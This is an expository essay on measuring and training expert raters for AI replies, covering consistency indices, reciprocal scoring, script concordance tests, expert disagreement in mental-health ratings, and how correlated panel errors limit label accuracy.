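The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau wanted a measure that needed neither outcomes nor agreement. They reasoned that a good judge gives different scores to different things and similar scores to the same thing on another day. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index combines the two:

index = discrimination / inconsistency

To calculate the index, an organiser has a rater score the same items at least twice. Suppose a rater gives three AI replies scores of 2, 5 and 8, and a week later gives them 3, 5 and 7. The average scores are 2.5, 5 and 7.5, which have a variance of 6.25. Multiplying this by the two rounds of scoring gives the rater's discrimination, 12.5. The repeated scores for each reply have variances of 0.5, 0 and 0.5, so the average inconsistency is 1/3. The index is discrimination divided by inconsistency, or 37.5. Another rater gives the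 replies 4, 5 and 6 the first time and 6, 4 and 5 the second. This rater's index is only 0.5, because the average scores are close together and every score changed between rounds.

Suppose a rater has the scale upside down and gives the best reply scores of 2 and 3 and the worst 8 and 7. The index is again 37.5. A rater who only counts words would also get a very high index. Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009) acknowledge in *Criteria for performance evaluation* that a high index is necessary but not sufficient for being a good judge.

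The researchers tested the index on two tasks with known right answers. Twenty students did sums and multiplications in their heads under time pressure, and twelve experienced golfers putted a ball towards a target from nine places. The researchers then ranked the participants by the index, by their accuracy, and by how close they came to the group's average answer. The index ranking correlated with the accuracy ranking at 0.46 for arithmetic and 0.68 for putting. The ranking by closeness to the group's average correlated more strongly with accuracy, at 0.70 and 0.89.

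Students and golfers who were nearer the consensus were usually nearer the truth as well, which supports the use of panels. But students have had years of marked homework, and golfers see where every ball stops, so their errors tended to scatter around the right answer. Weiss and colleagues recommend consensus as a substitute for correct answers when people do the task reasonably well. A developer would have to check at least some answers against outcomes to find out whether people do a new task that well.

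### Testing experts on a few known answers

A developer doesn't have to check every answer to test a panel. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) describes a method in which experts answer "seed" questions from their own field alongside the main questions. The organisers compare the seed answers with the true values and give more weight to the experts who did well. The method works only if experts who are good at the seed questions are also good at the main ones. Kahneman and Klein's example of an analyst who understands sales but not share prices gives reason to doubt this, so the two sets of questions need to be as similar as possible.

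Testing against outcomes can also keep raters honest. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reviews more than 25 ways of rewarding answers that nobody can check, and notes that a small chance of checking is often enough to encourage honesty. If experts forecast whether ten published studies will replicate, and know that at least one will be repeated and that their pay depends on it, their best policy is to forecast honestly for all ten. An AI developer could hide some replies with known outcomes among the live work and pay raters only for those. These would look like ordinary gold items, but their answers would come from hospital records or resolved forecasts instead of a panel.

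### Reciprocal scoring

For some questions, organisers can't hide test items with known answers among the live work, because no similar question has an answer yet. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed a method for these questions in *Reciprocal Scoring*. The organisers pick forecasters who have been unusually accurate on questions that did resolve, divide them into two groups that can't communicate, and ask each forecaster to predict the other group's median answer. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. The organisers can pay everyone within days, even if the question is about the next century. The method uses outcomes only to select the forecasters, and then scores them on agreement with the other group.

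Forecasters who are rewarded only for matching each other can win without finding the truth. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next hundred years and who win a prize only if they all give the same number. Someone who doesn't think will say zero, a quick internet search gives 100 million, and serious modelling gives 500 million. If all three give any one of these numbers, they win, and none of them can gain by switching alone. Each number is therefore an equilibrium, but the first two are useless to the organiser.

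To rule out the useless ones, Karger and colleagues assume that Anna always does the serious work and that Bob and Charlie know somebody in the group does, though they don't need to know it is Anna. They also assume that the prize is worth the effort and that everyone expects serious work to lead to the same number. Bob and Charlie can then win only by doing the work too. The argument holds for any number of forecasters.

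However, it holds because one different answer ruins the prize for everybody. In the version Karger and colleagues recommend, the prize depends on distance from the other group's median, which one hardworking person out of twelve hardly moves. Forecasters would need to believe that most of the other group is doing serious work. That is reasonable to believe about people with excellent records, but much less reasonable about a crowd of untested raters.

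A second model in the paper allows for forecasters who also care about the truth for its own sake. A forecaster's best answer is then a weighted average:

forecast = (α × best guess of the truth + π × best guess of the others' average) / (α + π)

Here α is how much the forecaster cares about being right, and π is the size of the prize. In the model, each forecaster has one unbiased piece of evidence and no reason to think the others are biased, so the forecaster's guess at the truth is the same as their guess at what the others will say, and they report it honestly. But suppose a forecaster thinks the truth is 500 million and expects the others to say 300 million. If α is 1 and π is 3, the best answer is 350 million, and if π rises to 9, it is 320 million. A bigger prize makes people work harder, but it also moves their answers closer to what they expect the others to say.

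### The main experiment

Karger and colleagues tested the idea in June 2021 with questions whose answers would be known within weeks. They recruited 1,479 people online and kept 1,284 after excluding those who rushed, failed attention checks or gave impossible answers. Each person forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including COVID-19 cases in New York, the price of oil, the temperature in Sydney and the number of earthquakes worldwide. They gave a middle estimate for each quantity and four others that marked out a range.

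The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. They told one group that the five people closest to the actual outcomes would win $100, and another that the five closest to a panel of "superforecasters" would. In the control group, five people won $100 by lottery. The panel's 17 members had been exceptionally accurate in an earlier forecasting tournament funded by the US government.

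In the table, zero is the control group's average error and one unit is its standard deviation, so lower numbers are better. The control group's median is below zero because a few very inaccurate forecasts raise its average.

| Group | People | Median error, middle estimate | Median error, all five estimates | Median minutes spent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
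| Scored on outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Scored on closeness to the panel | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

On the main measure, people who tried to match the panel were as accurate as people who tried to match reality. Both groups beat the control group by a modest amount, a little under a fifth of a standard deviation. On the second measure, which uses all five estimates, the group scored on the panel did slightly worse than the group scored on outcomes (p = 0.03). This difference may not mean much, because the measure adds up the distance of every estimate from the truth and so favours people who give narrow ranges, whether or not their confidence is justified. The group scored on outcomes gave narrower ranges on eight of the ten questions, going by each group's median answers.

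The result supports using a proven panel as a target, but the experiment's conditions favored it. Participants read in the instructions that superforecasters were known to be very accurate, so the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible. Lehmann points out that the method requires two similar groups to predict each other, and the experiment didn't do this. Ordinary people predicted a group of better forecasters, whose own prize depended on outcomes, so they had good reason to treat its answers as a stand-in for the truth.

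Participants also answered all ten questions in one sitting, with no feedback on their scores as they went. The experiment therefore shows that people try harder when they expect to be compared with a good panel. Raters in training repeatedly see the panel's answers and adjust to them, and the experiment didn't test whether this makes them more accurate.

A second study came closer to the real use. Two teams of about a dozen forecasters with excellent records spent two weeks in the summer of 2020 estimating how many lives various American COVID-19 policies would save. The teams had no contact, but they ranked the 13 options very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. Both teams expected a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order together to save the most lives. Later research supported some of the rankings, such as the low one for federal contact tracing.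 But it found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy. Karger and colleagues note that the order in their question was stricter than most real ones.

Nobody can know how many people would have died under policies the government didn't adopt, but events could check one kind of forecast the teams made, the number of deaths if policy stayed as it was. For 2020 their median was about 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 their median was about 110,000, and nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September, already more than the 300,000 that the forecasters thought had only a 5% chance of being exceeded. These errors show that people chosen for their accuracy can agree closely about policies while being far off about the epidemic itself, though one pandemic is a small test and the errors don't show that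 the ranking was wrong.

### What a forecaster gains by keeping quiet

Karger and colleagues themselves raise the most serious problem with reciprocal scoring. A forecaster might change their mind after reading an important article in a language few others know. The other team probably hasn't seen the article, so its median probably won't reflect it, and the forecaster can expect to earn more by ignoring it. The method then loses the information an organiser would most like to have. A rater who is paid to match a panel faces the same choice after learning of a drug interaction the panel overlooked.

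Their answer is to use large teams that share information freely. If each member of a 50-person team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that the whole team misses it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. The forecaster should then assume that the other team knows. The chance of a miss rises to 28% with teams of twelve, as in the COVID-19 study, and to 73% with three experts, the median size of a medical panel. These figures understate the problem, because whoever finds the article still has to persuade enough teammates to move the median.

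In an anonymous survey, seven of 19 forecasters in the COVID-19 study said they had sometimes reported something other than what they believed. They put the gap between their beliefs and their reports at 15% on average. Seven people said they had used their own team's median as a guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate. Four had expected the other team to be biased, and three thought they knew something it didn't. Other researchers have tried to recover this kind of knowledge by looking for the "surprisingly popular" answer, which more people choose than the group predicted.

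### Later tests and long-range AI questions

Lehmann reports one encouraging later test of a close relative of reciprocal scoring, in which organisers score each person against a combination of other people's forecasts. Atanasov and colleagues (2025) used this method for unlikely events and found that it made forecasts more accurate than no reward did, and about as accurate as scoring on outcomes. A different scheme did badly when Gao and colleagues (2014) had online workers play a simple game over many rounds, with pay that depended on how their reports compared with other people's. The workers soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid better, and a group on flat pay was more truthful. Telling the truth took no effort in that game, so flat pay had an advantage it wouldn't have in difficult forecasting. But the workers needed several rounds to learn to coordinate, so an experiment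 that lasts one sitting would probably have missed the problem.

Raters scored against a fixed answer key can't collude with it in this way, though over many rounds they could learn the panel's habits as well as its knowledge. Lehmann concludes that the evidence for all these methods is too thin to recommend them yet.

Forecasts about AI are an obvious use, since many of the important ones won't resolve for decades. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) proposed pairing every long-range question with a reciprocal one. For example, forecasters would estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 and also predict another strong team's answer. The researchers argued that forecasters could learn from this feedback because they would get a score within days. They also proposed breaking distant questions into steps. In one example, forecasters first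 consider whether AI will score above 70% on a programming test by 2030, then whether the world economy will be growing by more than 15% a year by 2045, and finally whether the catastrophe will happen.

This quick feedback meets only part of Kahneman and Klein's second condition. Forecasters would learn promptly and clearly what another team thinks, but nothing about 2070. Karger and colleagues concede that two teams may agree because they share a misconception, and they would trust such scores only where the scores are shown to reduce noise or bias, or to help predict events that people can check. The early steps do resolve, so organisers could see which forecasters got them right. The proposal leaves open how well accuracy on those steps predicts accuracy on the later ones, which would be tested in the tournaments.

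## The case for keeping expert disagreement in the training labels

Some researchers doubt that each practice item has one right answer, an assumption shared by developers who train raters to match a panel and critics who would test the panel first. They think experts often differ because they hold different standards, each of which a competent professional could defend, and that a single label then misrepresents the field.

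Suppose ten clinicians rate a chatbot's reply to a grieving user from 1 to 5. Five give it a 5 because it is warm and keeps the user talking, and five give it a 1 because it doesn't mention professional help. The average is 3, which suggests a mediocre reply, though none of the clinicians thinks it is mediocre. A vote between "good" and "bad" would be a tie, and one clinician changing sides would decide the label. A rater trained on either the average or the vote wouldn't learn that clinicians disagree, or what they disagree about.

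### From crowd workers to experts

Computer scientists first made this argument about crowd workers, who label data online for small payments. In *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued that disagreement among these workers often comes from real ambiguity in the item, and that developers lose information when they reduce the answers to one "gold" label. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found something similar in 2019 when people judged what one sentence implies about another. In 2022, Davani and colleagues showed that a majority vote can erase important differences between annotators. Cabitza and colleagues called in 2023 for a "perspectivist" approach, which keeps the separate answers in the data.

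Gordon and colleagues reported in 2022 that experts often fail to settle crowd workers' disagreements and add new ones of their own. A developer who thinks crowd workers disagree because they are amateurs may therefore not solve the problem by hiring experts.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 AI replies

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists graded 360 AI replies to invented messages about problems such as depression, psychosis and addiction. Four language models wrote the replies, and the psychiatrists didn't know which model had written each one. They first spent 90 minutes together going through the scales, rating practice replies and discussing their differences. Each then scored every reply alone, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors.

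| Factor | Intraclass correlation | A's average score | B's average score | C's average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
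| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

All eight intraclass correlations are below 0.40, which is poor by a common rule of thumb. Even for the average of the three psychiatrists' scores, the correlations range only from 0.22 to 0.56.

The psychiatrists tended to disagree most where a bad reply could do the most damage. Their scores lay an average of 0.60 points from the three-person mean on replies about suicidal thoughts and 0.57 on replies about self-harm, compared with 0.46 on replies about ADHD. The paper's abstract ranks suicide and self-harm highest for disagreement, but disagreement about hallucinations is marginally higher in the paper's figures. The differences between subjects are small. Scores of 3, 4 and 5 lie an average of 0.67 points from their mean, and scores of 4, 4 and 5 lie an average of 0.44 points from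 theirs, so the psychiatrists were typically a point or two apart on any subject.

After the ratings, Jafari and colleagues interviewed each psychiatrist and found three outlooks. Psychiatrist A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and mostly passed those that couldn't. B cared whether the user would go on to seek help, and counted a safe but cold reply as a failure if it made the person close the chat. C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances, which an AI can't see, and gave the lowest scores overall.

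The experts were furthest apart on boundaries, which covers how clearly a reply states the AI's limits. Expert C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. Expert A gave 170 replies a 4, and C gave 163 of those a 2. C explained that a reply earned a high score only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

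Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would have resolved the psychiatrists' disagreement. They argue that the psychiatrists had understood the scales, so one of them would have had to give up a clinical philosophy to reach agreement, and that a longer session might have produced conformity instead of better judgment.

### What three raters can show

The three psychiatrists in the study still disagreed after 90 minutes of preparation, but this doesn't show that their disagreement was irreducible. Most of Raczynski's essay raters trained for six hours or more, and the *ADAPTS* raters had to reach a set level of agreement before they could start. The psychiatrists had no such threshold, and Jafari and colleagues accept that better calibration might have helped.

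With only one psychiatrist per outlook, the study can't separate the effect of the outlook from that of the person. Psychiatrist A may be a lenient grader who explains the leniency as putting safety first. A stronger study would recruit several psychiatrists with each outlook and check whether those who share an outlook agree more with each other than with the rest. It would also have each psychiatrist rate some replies twice, to measure how much of the disagreement comes from individuals rating inconsistently.

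Some of the dispute over boundaries may come from the scale. A 2 means the reply has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. A 4 means it states its role clearly and recommends professional care when needed. A reply that never mentions being an AI, doesn't diagnose anything and sends the user to a doctor fits neither description, and A and C seem to have scored such replies in opposite ways. If the developers had asked about the disclaimer and the referral separately, the psychiatrists might have agreed on both. They would still have differed over how much a disclaimer matters, a policy question that a developer can settle and write down.

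The paper also misreads its own harm scales. On both scales a 5 means no harm, so C's high scores mean that C rated the replies as safer than the other two experts did. The paper takes these scores as a sign that C saw the most danger, and therefore as evidence of a coherent, strict outlook. If C did use the scales upside down, training can correct that kind of mistake.

Low intraclass correlations can also arise when the items are much alike. Most of the replies were fairly safe, so they differed little in actual harm, and even small disagreements between the psychiatrists would lower the correlation. This doesn't explain the result for boundaries, where A and C were on average 1.7 points apart.

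Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, had three experts answer 21 questions about the support people gave each other in 200 text conversations. With little or no training, the experts reached a median weighted kappa of 0.58. Kappa was 0.77 on how much practical advice a reply gave, which is visible in the text, but only 0.29 on whether a reply communicated an understanding of the other person's experience. Kumar and colleagues suggest that low agreement may mean a question is too vague and needs more work. The numbers aren't directly comparable with those in the psychiatric study, because the conversations and the statistics differ. But they give a developer reason to rewrite a question before concluding that experts have irreconcilable values.

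### Trying to copy one expert at a time

If experts hold different standards, a developer might train a separate automated judge on each expert. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* with nine experts, three language-technology researchers and six people from the IT industry. The experts had scored business proposals that AI systems generated from patents, rating six qualities such as technical validity, market size and innovativeness. Lin's team then tried to make a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, match each expert's scores on proposals it hadn't seen, 438 in all.

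The model was tested in four ways: with only the instructions, with a few of the expert's scores as examples, after further training on those scores, and after an edit to a small part of its internal weights. With only the instructions, it matched the expert's score exactly 2% to 34% of the time, depending on the expert. Even the best method for each expert reached only 23% to 46%.

The experts also filled in a questionnaire about their background, their criteria and the reasons for their scores on some example proposals. When Lin and colleagues added an expert's stated criteria to the edit, accuracy fell for seven of the nine experts, in one case from 32% to 18%, and rose for one. Lin and colleagues conclude that expert judgment is partly tacit, but note that the experts described their criteria after scoring the proposals and may have been rationalising.

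About three months later, the experts rescored some of the proposals. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. The paper doesn't give the number of repeated scores, but the percentages could come from as few as eight. If the result holds up, each label reflects an expert's judgment on one day, and some of the apparent difference between experts' standards comes from individual experts scoring differently from day to day.

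These results are weaker evidence about experts than the paper suggests. The researchers measured how far each expert's scores were from those of one small model, and a model can fail to copy even a perfectly consistent person. On innovativeness, it matched the experts only 4% of the time, while random guessing on a five-point scale would match 20% of the time. That suggests the model had a strong bias, such as scoring every idea too high. Still, the finding about stated criteria fits the evidence that human raters learn more from practice and feedback than from explanations.

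### Training raters against a spread of answers

Keeping the experts' separate answers requires a way to score trainees against them. Medical schools have used one, the script concordance test, since Bernard Charlin and colleagues introduced it in about 2000. A "script" is the organised knowledge an experienced doctor brings to a familiar kind of case.

Sibert, Darmoni and colleagues (2005), in *Online clinical reasoning assessment with the Script Concordance test*, give an example for urologists. A 25-year-old man has fallen off a motorcycle and broken his pelvis. If you were thinking of a ruptured urethra, and then found bleeding from the urethra, how would that change your hypothesis? Candidates answer on a scale from −2 (almost eliminated) through 0 (no effect) to +2 (it can only be this). A panel of specialists has already answered the same question, each working alone, and their answers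 become the key:

credit = number of experts who chose the answer / number who chose the most popular answer

Suppose that six of ten experts choose +1, three choose +2 and one chooses 0.

| Answer | Experts who chose it | Credit under a majority key | Credit in the script concordance test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| +1 | 6 | 1 | 6/6 = 1 |
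| +2 | 3 | 0 | 3/6 = 0.5 |

A candidate's total score is the average credit across all questions, multiplied by 100. A developer could ask AI raters similar questions, using ten pharmacists' answers as the key. For example, if you thought a reply that recommends ibuprofen was safe, and then learned that the user takes a blood thinner, how would that change your rating?

In the example, the experts' own average credit is (6 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.17) / 10, or about 0.77. A candidate who always guesses the most popular answer gets full credit and beats the average expert. The key therefore records the disagreement, but trainees scored against it still learn to look for the majority's answer. A developer who wanted raters to learn the spread of expert answers could ask them to predict how the experts had split, and score the prediction.

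Some evidence suggests that script concordance tests measure skill. In *Construct validity of script concordance testing*, general practitioners averaged 70 points and students 65, and fourth-year students did better than third-year students. In *Examining response process validity of script concordance testing*, students wrote down their reasons, and 99.4% of the answers that earned partial credit came with reasons in line with the experts', so the credit mostly didn't go to lucky guesses. But Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in their guidelines for writing such tests, *Script Concordance Tests*, infer that a candidate who often agrees with the panel is making the best use of the information. This is the usual inference from agreement to accuracy, and giving partial credit doesn't make it more reliable.

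### Problems with the answer key

Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013), in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test*, argued that this kind of scoring makes the answer key logically inconsistent and advised against it. For example, if five experts think a finding makes a diagnosis more likely and four think it makes the diagnosis less likely, the first answer earns 1 point and the second earns 0.8, although the finding can't do both.

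The scoring also rewards caution. A reanalysis of an earlier test showed that candidates could raise their scores drastically by never using the ends of the scale, and that someone who answered 0 to every question would have outscored most of the people who took the test honestly. Answering 0 scores well because experts' answers often scatter around it. If four experts choose −1, three choose 0 and three choose +1, a candidate who knows nothing and answers 0 earns 0.75. An AI rater who learned to answer this way would treat most new facts about a user as irrelevant.

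The test's supporters replied that the reanalysis used one test with a panel of only eight. Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores*, repeated the check on three tests with panels of 16 to 42. Always answering 0 would have scored 52 to 53, while the people who took the tests averaged 59 to 68, so the strategy no longer beat most of them. It still beat random guessing, which scored 36 to 43, and on one test it matched the average medical student. They found no sign that real candidates were using it. They propose limiting the questions on which most experts choose 0, but then the test can't properly check whether people recognise irrelevant information. In a commentary on their paper, Custers (2018), in *The script concordance test*, added that students would soon learn to avoid 0 instead.

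Some of the answers that earn credit are also wrong. Duggan and Charlin (2012), in *Summative assessment of 5th year medical students' clinical reasoning*, describe a test with seven panels of 10 to 16 specialists. One question asked whether a chest X-ray showing areas of collapse made a certain lung scan more or less useful for a patient who might have a blood clot in the lung. The scan is less accurate in such patients, but some panel members didn't know this, and the scoring key would have given unacceptable answers up to 0.87 of a mark. Duggan and Charlin attribute such errors partly to specialists being out of touch with areas outside their own. They dropped this question and others on which the panel was badly split, which removed some of the disagreement the method was designed to preserve.

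The choice of panel also affects scores. Peyrony, Hutin and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of panelists' experience on script concordance test scores of medical students*, gave a 30-question test to 985 French medical students, analysed the results of 935 and scored the same answers against different panels. With 20 experts on each panel, the median score was 69.1 against resident doctors, 67.1 against physicians with a few years' experience and 65.4 against more experienced physicians.

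Peyrony and colleagues call these differences weak and suggest that junior doctors could serve on panels. The choice of panel mattered more for individual students. When the same answers were scored with the experienced physicians' key instead of the residents', most students' scores changed by between a loss of 12 points and a gain of 4, which could turn a pass into a fail. The comparison can't show which panel was better, because none of the panels had been tested against patient outcomes.

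### Telling a standard from a mistake

The lung-scan question shows why a developer can't keep every expert answer and call the result a range of perspectives. The votes can split in the same way whether an expert applied a different standard, lacked some knowledge or misclicked. The reasons experts give for their answers help to distinguish these causes.

Perdrix (2026) asked 16 experienced physiotherapists to justify each of their answers to 21 questions. Of the 336 answers, 37 appeared not to fit the expert's own justification, though more than half of those justifications were only incomplete. One physiotherapist gave reasons that fitted the answers but seemed to misunderstand five of the cases, and two researchers who checked them independently judged all five answers invalid. A statistical search for unusual answers found only three of the 37 mismatches and missed all six of the clearest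 ones.

Lineberry, Hornos and colleagues (2019), in *Experts' responses in script concordance tests*, had ten Argentine gastroenterologists answer 15 cases again nine months after serving on a panel. Their new answers agreed only weakly with their old ones (weighted kappa 0.33). Some of their reasons depended on what was available where they worked, which is a legitimate reason to differ, but one a test writer could remove by describing the hospital. After reading their colleagues' reasons, the experts changed their answers 20% of the time and generally found the other views moderately convincing, so some of the disagreement remained.

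A developer can also check whether disagreements between raters follow anything known about the raters. *Taking Rater Exposure to Trainees Into Account When Explaining Rater Variability* (Boscardin, Wijnen-Meijer and ten Cate) proposes treating raters as "meaningfully idiosyncratic". The researchers analysed ratings of 60 new medical graduates in a simulated hospital ward. Three clinicians who had seen different amounts of the graduate's work rated each one. Differences between raters made up 19% of the variance in ratings of communication with colleagues, and 15% after adjusting for what each rater had seen. The adjustment made no difference for four of the seven qualities rated. Most of the disagreement remained unexplained, so it could have been insight or noise.

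### Why a rater still has to decide

People who favour consensus labels can accept that experts hold different standards but still want one answer for each item. For example, a rater has to pass or fail a chatbot's reply to a suicidal user, and the reply either says that the chatbot isn't a professional or doesn't. *The psychometric properties of five scoring methods* (2005) starts from the same premise, that medical assessments require a single best answer. It compared two scoring methods that give partial credit with three that accept only one answer, and Lubarsky and colleagues report that all five performed much alike. If so, the extra detail in a partial-credit answer key adds little when the aim is only to rank trainees.

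Custers objects that it is unfair to deny students credit for an answer that some experts share, and would use the test for practice and discussion but not for exams. An AI developer who uses the test to decide which raters to keep faces the same objection.

A developer who has to decide on one label can still keep the individual votes. Suppose all ten clinicians on a panel call one reply safe, but only six call another safe. A majority label marks both as safe. If the developer has kept the votes, a crisis service can send the second reply to a human reviewer while a general chatbot lets it through. Jafari and colleagues recommend using disagreement in this way, as a signal for caution, and asking experts to state their outlook before they rate. They would still use ordinary averages for qualities on which experts agree well enough. Their larger worry is about reward models that learn from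 averages on qualities where experts don't.

Separate votes are most useful when the developer knows who the users will be. A crisis service could give more weight to clinicians whose approach suits people in danger. The developer of a general chatbot can't know whether the next user will be in crisis or just curious about coping strategies, and Jafari and colleagues consider choosing a standard during the conversation an unsolved problem. Until someone solves it, the developer has to choose a default standard and train raters to apply it.

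## Whether matching the panel means being right

Some claims, such as the claim that a dose is safe, are true or false regardless of what the panel thinks. For these claims, a developer needs to know how well a rater's score against the panel indicates the rater's accuracy.

### What the score measures

Suppose a panel labels AI replies safe or unsafe and gets a share p of them right. A rater gets a share a right, and the rater's mistakes are unrelated to the panel's. The two give the same label when both are right, which happens on a × p of the replies. They also give the same label when both are wrong, because a yes/no question has only one wrong answer, and this happens on (1 − a) × (1 − p) of the replies. Adding the two gives

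agreement = ap + (1 − a)(1 − p)

| Rater's accuracy | Agreement if the panel is right 60% of the time | If 80% | If 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 52% | 56% | 59% |
| 80% | 56% | 68% | 77% |
| 95% | 59% | 77% | 90.5% |
| 100% | 60% | 80% | 95% |

If the panel is right 80% of the time, a rater who is right on 80% of replies scores 68%, and one who is right on 95% scores 77%. On a 50-item test, luck typically moves a score by six or seven points, so the weaker rater will sometimes score higher. A perfect rater scores 80%, because they are marked wrong wherever the panel is wrong. Luck aside, nobody can score above 80% without sharing some of the panel's mistakes, and a rater who shares all of them scores 100% while being right on only 80% of replies. A strict pass mark can therefore exclude the most accurate raters.

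The formula gives the same result if a and p are swapped. A score of 74% could come from a rater who is right 90% of the time and a panel that is right 80% of the time, or the other way round, so the score can't show which of them is the better judge.

Trained raters are unlikely to make mistakes independently of the panel, since they have spent hours studying its labels. Let c be the share of the panel's mistakes that a rater repeats. On replies the panel got right, agreeing with the panel and being right are the same thing. On replies it got wrong, the rater agrees on a share c and is right on the remaining 1 − c. The gap between the rater's two scores is therefore

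agreement − accuracy = (1 − p)(2c − 1)

Agreement overstates the accuracy of anyone who repeats more than half of the panel's mistakes, and understates it for anyone who repeats fewer.

Suppose the panel is right on 80% of replies. Before training, a rater gives the correct label on 80% of the replies the panel got right and repeats 30% of the panel's mistakes, so the rater's agreement with the panel is 70% and accuracy is 78%. After training, the rater is correct on 90% of the replies the panel got right but repeats 80% of its mistakes, having learned the panel's bad reasons along with its good ones. Agreement rises to 88% while accuracy falls to 76%, so a developer who tracks only agreement would consider the training a success.

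### Why more experts don't remove a shared mistake

A developer who worries about the panel's mistakes will probably think of adding experts. That works well when their errors are independent, but much less well when they are correlated. If k experts score a reply and the errors of any two of them correlate at r, the average of their scores is as precise as the average of this many independent experts:

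effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The formula follows from the variance of an average. A larger panel reduces only the part of the error that the experts don't share. Clemen and Winkler worked out the consequences in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985).

| Number of experts | Effective number if r = 0.1 | If r = 0.3 | If r = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
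| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

When experts' errors are correlated at r = 0.3, the average of ten experts is only as accurate as the average of 2.7 independent ones, and no panel can match more than 3.3. If each expert's score is typically off by 0.6 points, the average of ten independent experts will be off by about 0.19. With correlated errors, it will be off by 0.36, and adding a thousand more experts would only reduce that to 0.33.

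Votes have a similar limit. *In Search of Ambiguity* (Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, 2021) points out that a majority vote can amplify a bias that workers share. For example, protective parents might all rate a film more strictly than teenagers would, and a panel of only such parents would consistently return the strict rating.

Suppose three experts each judge 80% of replies correctly, but they all learned from a textbook that omits a certain drug interaction. The interaction matters in 7% of the replies, and all three get those wrong. On the rest, they err independently about 14% of the time. The correlation between any two experts' errors is then 0.3.

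| | Independent errors | Shared textbook error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority of 3 is right | 89.6% | 88.1% |
| Majority of 9 is right | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Majority of a very large panel is right | almost 100% | 93% |
| Unanimous label from 3 is wrong | 1.5% | 11% |

The shared error barely lowers the accuracy of a three-expert majority, but it does more harm to unanimous labels, which people trust most. A developer who keeps only the unanimous items for a certification test would expect about one wrong answer in 65 but would get one in nine. Raters would also see the same mistake repeatedly, with the same convincing explanation from the textbook.

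Researchers can measure how strongly real experts' errors correlate only if they have several experts' separate answers and the outcome for the same items. Most panel studies have only the answers. Some of the closest evidence comes from physicians who determine causes of death.

### Twenty-four physicians and 12,542 deaths

Most deaths in low- and middle-income countries happen at home, without a doctor. Health researchers use verbal autopsies to find out what these people died of. An interviewer asks the family about the final illness, and a physician reads the answers and names a cause. Like someone grading AI answers, the physician judges a written record by a set of rules and almost never learns the true answer.

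Lozano, Lopez and colleagues (2011), in *Performance of physician-certified verbal autopsies*, tested physicians on hospital deaths whose causes were already known, from six sites in India, Mexico, the Philippines and Tanzania. The researchers fixed the diagnostic criteria before collecting data. For most deaths, the criteria required a positive laboratory test or X-ray as well as signs of illness that medical staff had seen and recorded. Interviewers then questioned the families.

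Twenty-four practising physicians took a three-day course and read interviews that the researchers assigned at random. For each death, one physician read the interview without the family's account of medical care. For half the deaths, another physician read a version that included what the family had learned from doctors, any medical records they had kept, and their own story of the illness.

The main measure was chance-corrected concordance, which Murray, Lozano and colleagues (2014), in *Using verbal autopsy to measure causes of death*, define for each cause as

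concordance = (share of deaths from the cause that the physicians identified − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N)

where N is the number of causes on the list. A physician who guessed among 34 causes would be right once in 34 times and would score zero. The last two columns of the table convert the average scores back into plain percentages.

| Age group | Causes on the list | Concordance without care history | With care history | Share identified without it | Share identified with it |
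| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adults | 34 | 29.7% | 44.6% | 32% | 46% |
| Children | 21 | 36.3% | 47.8% | 39% | 50% |
| Newborns | 6 | 27.6% | 33.3% | 40% | 44% |

Physicians did well on causes of death that a family can hardly miss, such as road accidents, drowning and bites from venomous animals. They did badly on pneumonia, kidney failure, stomach cancer and epilepsy. They also put far too many adult deaths into the leftover category "other noncommunicable diseases", and the number they put there was unrelated to the correct number. Some physicians were clearly better than others, even though all had taken the same course.

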